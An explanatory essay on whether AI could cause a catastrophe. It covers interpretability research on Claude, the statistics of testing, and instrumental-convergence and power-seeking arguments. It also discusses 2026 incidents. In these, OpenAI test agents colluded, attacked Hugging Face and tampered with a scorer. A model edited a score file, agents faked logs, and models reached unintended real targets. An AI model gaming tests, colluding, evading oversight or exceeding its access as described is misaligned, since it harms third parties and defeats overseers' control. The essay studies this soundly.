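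An engineer explains the chip in layers. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and storage units, and these carry out a program's instructions one at a time. None of the methods tested for such layers. Starting a game also uses many circuits at once, and Jonas and Kording think they would have done better if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known that processors contain adders and searched for them. They blame the methods and don't claim that neuroscientists could never understand a chip.

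Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that a scientist might produce a description of the chip that would satisfy an engineer by working out what each module does and then using the wiring diagram, but it adds that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Nobody designed the modules of a neural network either, because developers grow these systems rather than craft them, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jonas and Kording could reject the idea that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong only because they had the chip's design to check against. Researchers who study a language model have no such design, so they could more easily accept a similar mistake as true.

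### How a Claude model adds

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Because a single unit in such a network often has many unrelated functions, the researchers trained a second, more readable model to approximate the first. It had 30 million components, called features, many of which were active only for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. For a given question, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by changing activity inside the original model.

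For example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first.

They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59:

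1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers. They represent adding something near 36 to something near 60, and lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. At the same time, other features respond to the last digits. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

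When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

The model may not have been lying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through changes to its weights that improved its answers. Nothing in this process made its explanations match the way it calculates.

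The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in places where a reader would see no sum, such as a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the article's date, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

People also give false accounts of how they think. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other one. Many do not notice, and explain why they preferred a face they had rejected. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, compares findings like this with the addition result. The model's mistaken account is therefore not unique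 to machines, but it does mean that asking a model what it is trying to do is an unreliable way to find out.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their readable model does not reproduce the original exactly, and their method does not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to take information from.

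### Words the model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes another way of reading Claude models. The researchers calculated how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them, for each word, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model say it. By looking for these patterns while the model is working, researchers can list the words it is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

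Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" was active before the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer became "6". In another case, a model that was supposed to improve a system's performance edited the file of scores instead. The pattern for "manipulation", which an inspector would want to see, was active as the model typed the false figures.

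These patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they may account for a larger share of its behaviour, because a small part of the activity can have a large effect. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, the model almost entirely lost its ability to reason in several steps. It still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, so much of what a model does doesn't depend on these patterns. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, but when asked to continue it, wrote in Spanish, although anyone relying on the list of words would have expected French.

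Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, reviewed this work at Anthropic's request and reproduced some of it on a model from another company. He was impressed by it, but writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the method shows which concepts a model is storing, not how it computes them. He expects it to miss some concepts and report others wrongly. A reader of the review then tried the method on a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The method scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a program that only looked at which words the model had used. The reader had decided in advance that only a larger difference would count as a success. This was one informal test, but safety inspectors would want the method to detect this kind of concealment.

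Nobody seems to have measured what share of a model's behaviour interpretability can explain, and it is not clear what the measure should be. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks but accepts that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. It proposes measuring progress in narrower ways, such as replacing part of a model's activity with what an explanation predicts and checking whether the model still works as well.

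Researchers disagree about how well people will be able to read what AI systems have learned. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to their leading method. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that something like an MRI scan for AI might exist within five to ten years. At the time, his company wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", and work since then has not changed that.

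### Turning the argument round

Our ignorance of how minds work justifies dismissing AGI risk only if it prevents developers from building AGI. If they can build a capable system without understanding it, that ignorance is a reason for concern, because they can't confirm by inspection that the system has the objective they intended. They have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations that somebody tried. A system with an unintended objective may behave as intended in all of them, as the CoinRun program did while the coin was on the right.

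Simple arithmetic shows how much a clean record can establish. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails once in a thousand requests, on average, has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer whose system has passed 3,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. But if the system handles a million requests a day, it could still fail hundreds of times daily. To be equally confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

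Even this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. If they are not, running more tests may not help. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

A skeptic can fairly reply that failing to confirm that a system has a good objective is not evidence that it has a bad one. The reversed argument shows that developers are not entitled to be certain the objective is good, but it doesn't show how likely it is that anything is wrong. Estimating that likelihood requires looking at how often training has produced unintended objectives and how serious they were.

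The skeptic could add that inspection can be useful without being complete. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Even on ordinary requests, the patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of its answers, but not in an unmodified model. That is a valuable result, but the researchers knew there was something to find. If they saw no suspicious words in a new model, they could not conclude that it was safe, because the method detects only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and may miss others.

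### Horses, markets and other people

People already live with many things whose workings they cannot read. A rider can't inspect a horse's intentions, no trader can fully explain the stock market, and nobody has direct access to another person's thoughts. People still ride, invest and marry, so opacity alone is not intolerable. But these cases are safer for reasons that may or may not apply to AI.

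| | Long experience | Limited power | Shared nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Thousands of years | Yes | Partly, as fellow mammals |
| Markets | Centuries | Only partly | Their members are mostly people |
| Other people | All of human history | Usually | Yes |
| A new AI model | Months | Depends on what it can access | Only partly |

People have bred horses for thousands of years, often choosing the calmer ones, and next year's foals will be much like this year's. A horse can kill its rider, but it can't do much harm beyond its reach.

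Markets are less reassuring. On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth, and economists still argue about why. Stock exchanges responded with rules that automatically halt trading after a steep fall. These rules work even if nobody understands the crash. AI developers can use automatic limits in the same way, provided the system can't get round them.

We understand other people largely because they resemble us. We know what hunger, shame and affection are like, so we can often guess what a stranger will do. But we still make serious mistakes. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with their money for decades because he reported steady profits that he had invented. Societies therefore limit people's power as well as judging their character. Banks require a second signature for large payments, and voters can remove a government. A ruler who escapes such limits can do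 far more damage than a dishonest accountant.

Limited power is the protection that carries over best to AI, since developers can restrict what a system can do without understanding how it works. A model that drafts letters for someone to check is much safer than one that can send money. However, companies are giving their models more access to make them more useful, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past the restrictions meant to contain them.

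Experience with AI models carries over less well. Chatbots have so many users that developers can collect a huge record of how a model behaves in a few months, but they then replace it with one that may behave differently. Copies of a model also have the same weights, so a fault in one will be in every copy, whereas other horses may not share one horse's fear of umbrellas.

AI models share something of our nature, because they learn from human writing. Dehaene and colleagues see close parallels between the patterns that Gurnee's team found and the way people hold a thought in mind. They also advise caution, because the models lack a body and a lasting memory of their own past, and have a different sense of self. The addition example is a good reason for this caution, because the model explained its calculation just as a person would but had done it in another way.

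### Can behaviour be enough?

There is a good case for relying on behaviour. An objective here means what a system tends to bring about across varied circumstances, so watching the system is a direct way to discover its objective. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* questions whether examining the brain's components is the best way to explain behaviour, and cites the microprocessor study as a sobering example. Someone who watched Donkey Kong for five minutes would have learned more about the game than Jonas and Kording could have from the transistors. Doctors also had good reason to prescribe aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked.

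The difficulty is that "across varied circumstances" includes circumstances nobody has tried. An explanation of how a system works is valuable mainly because it applies to these too. Someone who has read a chess engine's scoring rule can tell what it will aim for in a new position, while an observer who has only watched its games has to assume it will go on as it has so far.

Aspirin shows both the strength of behavioural evidence and its limits. It had been on sale for about eighty years, and millions of patients had taken it, before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that can follow a viral infection in children. But each case harmed one child, and once doctors knew of the danger they could stop giving aspirin to children. Behavioural evidence is often good enough when people can survive the failures that tests missed and correct them afterwards. This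 is true of most of what chatbots do now, but would not be true of a system whose first serious failure left nobody able to correct it.

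## Is an unintended objective enough for a catastrophe?

An unintended objective is not enough by itself. The CoinRun program had one, and the only result was that it ran past some coins. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to be capable of enormous damage, have enough access to the world to do it, and keep going until it was too late to correct it. Some people answer the argument from lack of understanding by saying that a dangerous machine need not be human-like. They still have to show that a single system could meet all the conditions above.

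The risk depends heavily on how likely each of the four steps is. Suppose someone thinks a future AGI has a 50% chance of having a seriously unintended objective, and that such a system has a 50% chance each of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, gaining the access it needs, and escaping correction. The chance of all four is about 6%. With 90% at each step it is about 66%, and with 10% it is one in 10,000, so two people can accept the same argument and still disagree widely about the risk. The steps also affect one another, because a more capable system will probably be better at gaining access and avoiding correction.

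### Means to almost any end

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. If some instrumental goals help with almost every objective, we can predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its objective.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Without special precautions, he says, it would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and gather resources in order to play chess. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. An ordinary chess engine has none of these drives because it chooses only among legal moves, whereas Omohundro's robot can choose among actions in the world and work out their consequences.

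Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since afterwards it would no longer work towards the old one. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, which can copy themselves, keeping their goals may matter more than surviving.

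He objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately change its goals if others could inspect them and would only make deals with an agent that valued keeping its promises.

A reason to do something can also be outweighed. A machine that would gain a little by staying switched on might lose much more if its owners caught it resisting shutdown. The thesis therefore supports a weaker prediction about a system that people can easily watch and overpower than about one they cannot.

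### Three goals in four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible score over time.

Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. The machine prefers one of the four outcomes and does whatever leads to it. If we pick the preferred outcome at random, the machine will stay on in three cases out of four. It does so even if it has no wish to survive, because it can't reach most of the outcomes once it is off.

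The same majority appears if we start from any set of scores. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the scores 9, 6, 4 and 1 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and in the other 18 the machine scores highest by staying on. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean most rearrangements of the scores. With 99 outcomes that need the machine to be on, plus shutdown, staying on scores highest in 99% of the rearrangements.

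"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, it measures power as the best score an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, while one that can choose the best of three outcomes gets 0.75. Keeping options open can also be harmless. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would close off options.

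The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average score over an unlimited future. A machine that cared only about its next step would gain nothing from having more outcomes within reach later. The proof is also about avoiding shutdown, not harming people. Turner and colleagues suspect that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would mean taking it from others.

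### From the theorem to trained systems

Developers do not choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others. Suppose developers try to train a machine to prefer shutdown on request and succeed nine times in ten. If its preferred outcome is random the rest of the time, the chance that it prefers to stay on falls from 75% to 7.5%.

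Even the mistakes are not random, because training favours objectives that are easy to learn, as it apparently did with the CoinRun program. The three-in-four figure is therefore not an estimate for any real system. The counting still gives developers a reason not to assume that a mistaken objective will favour shutdown, since few objectives do so by accident.

Trained networks are also rarely optimal, and the theorem covers only optimal policies. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to policies that come within a fixed margin of the best score. In the example, an agent that always came within 0.1 of the best score would still average at least 0.65 by staying on, against at most 0.5 after shutdown. This answers the objection for nearly optimal agents, but nobody can show that a large network comes that close in a complicated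 world. A less capable network might never find out that staying on would help.

Bostrom argues that a machine would have a reason to preserve itself if it could serve its goal better by staying on. His argument does not depend on an instinct for self-preservation, which LeCun may be right to say machines will lack unless somebody builds one in.

LeCun made a stronger point in a 2019 online debate with Russell, when discussing a robot that has to stay on to fetch coffee. He said the robot has no reason to stay on once it has brought the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He is right about errands, but many jobs that companies want to give AI agents are more open-ended, such as keeping a computer network secure. The safeguards would also have to survive training, which can teach a neural network something its designers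 didn't intend.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Neither side can use a count of outcomes to settle what trained systems will do. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. The largest began in July as an OpenAI test of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden item, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

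OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

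METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* compares them to exam candidates looking for the answer key, but within hours of making contact they had a general way to work out the flags. They expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on deceiving the scorer or tampering with it. They were wrong about the scorer, and METR understands that OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to defeat.

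This was specification gaming by many agents. Their objective was a passing score, and information from another company's computers was a means to it, much as Omohundro had predicted for his chess robot. A "motive" here need only be an objective and a means to it. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the exchanges looked eerily like people talking because models communicate in English. METR's reading relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, and a model's account of its own workings can be false, as it was when Claude explained its addition. In this case, though, the agents' messages and actions support the same reading. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes METR's admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement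 and reliability than human researchers".

The agents did not behave as if survival were their highest aim. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of METR's investigators, describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. Several of these agents ended their runs early. LeCun could fairly cite this as evidence against an instinct for self-preservation. It also fits Bostrom's account, because he expected copies of a program to matter less than the goal they share.

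The harm was limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data and login details for its internal messaging system. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data or the service, though OpenAI was the company responsible.

People were slow to correct the agents. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. METR found that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended then.

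Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with some people's claim that the attack was a marketing stunt, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also disputes.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, has a more serious objection. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the attack, and that talk of machine intent helps the company avoid responsibility. She may well be right about the engineering. But whether or not the agents had intentions in her sense, they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and a developer's carelessness is one way a dangerous system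 could gain access to the world.

### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which somebody had mistakenly connected its models to the internet during security tests. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 was pursuing a fictional target but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another case, an internal research model got into unrelated accounts and then withdrew. The models were doing roughly what they had been told to do in the tests, but to the wrong targets, so the incidents are better evidence about access than about unintended objectives.

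On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context (the text a model is working from), but never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure of the cause, but suspects it may be safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. More people were using agents by then and more journalists were looking for such stories, so the count does not show that individual agents had become more dangerous. People can also blame AI too quickly. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems in November, the US homeland security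 secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators found causes such as a software bug and a router installation.

### The case for limited risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a good case for limited risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A capable system can cause a loss of control only if it gains enough power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that superintelligence will gain this power, so they concentrate on giving it the right objectives. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

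They think other fields of engineering already offer many ways to do this. Auditors can check a system before its release, and monitors can watch it afterwards. A circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its job. None of these methods requires anyone to understand the model's weights. The two are less hopeful about having a person approve every action, because that person may start approving actions without checking them, or the company may lose out to a less careful competitor.

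They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and later closed. They admit that this protection has gaps. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and they accept that a company's eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort if its agent controlled almost every consumer device.

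The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them. The agents could reach things that their tasks did not require, and tighter restrictions might well have stopped the attack. But OpenAI had the expertise and good reasons to contain its agents, and still failed. Customers could not have punished OpenAI beforehand, because the test was internal and one of the main models was an unreleased prototype.

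The case also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. If that is wrong, restrictions that contain today's agents may not contain later ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the thesis that people can limit the risk by controlling AI systems without also giving them the right objectives. A sensible developer would try to do both, since either could fail.

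Goertzel is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks those who predict doom mistake intelligence for pure optimisation, and that a mind able to improve itself would tend towards nuance and adapt to those around it. Something that understood the universe deeply could in theory still pursue a narrow goal stubbornly, but he thinks this is unlikely. Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal is also only about what is possible, so the two really disagree about what developers are likely to produce.

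The July agents are a small piece of evidence against Goertzel. They organised research projects and divided up the work, all for a test score. They often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks, but they did not extend that generosity to Hugging Face. They fell well short of the general intelligence he has in mind, so he can reply that a deeper mind would have behaved better.

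He also argues that AGI would be safer if thousands or millions of people had a say in its development, because it would be less likely to serve one group's narrow aims. That might help against a tyrant who wants to use AGI, but it would help less against accidents, since more developers means more chances that one of them is careless.

### How far from a catastrophe?

The harm from these incidents was very far from catastrophic. Companies lost data and had to repair their systems, and the reports mention no deaths. It is harder to judge how close the agents' behaviour was to the kind that could cause a catastrophe. Cotra writes that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI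 company. Those copies might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until governments and armies depended on systems that the copies controlled.

Her percentage is an impression, and she gives no scale for checking it. At each later stage, people would also have to miss the problem or fail to act on it. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, METR judged in early 2026, before the attack, that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not ones able to withstand serious security measures.

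Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but people could recover from a loss of that size. It would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if people could not regain control.

Whether the July attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The situation with OpenAI's agents arguably fit that description for a few days. The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts published in February 2026, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, a stricter definition that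 the attack did not meet. The report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in a September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. According to Hindustan Times, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two judgements are compatible because the system card covers one model and Hubinger was talking about its successors. Both come from inside a company that sells the technology, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate.

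The biggest difference between these incidents and a catastrophe is that people could still correct what went wrong. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off, and once the company knew what had happened, it could investigate and change its safeguards. A catastrophe would require systems that kept operating even when people knew about them and tried to stop them, or that stayed hidden until it was too late. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden more from human investigators if they had tried.
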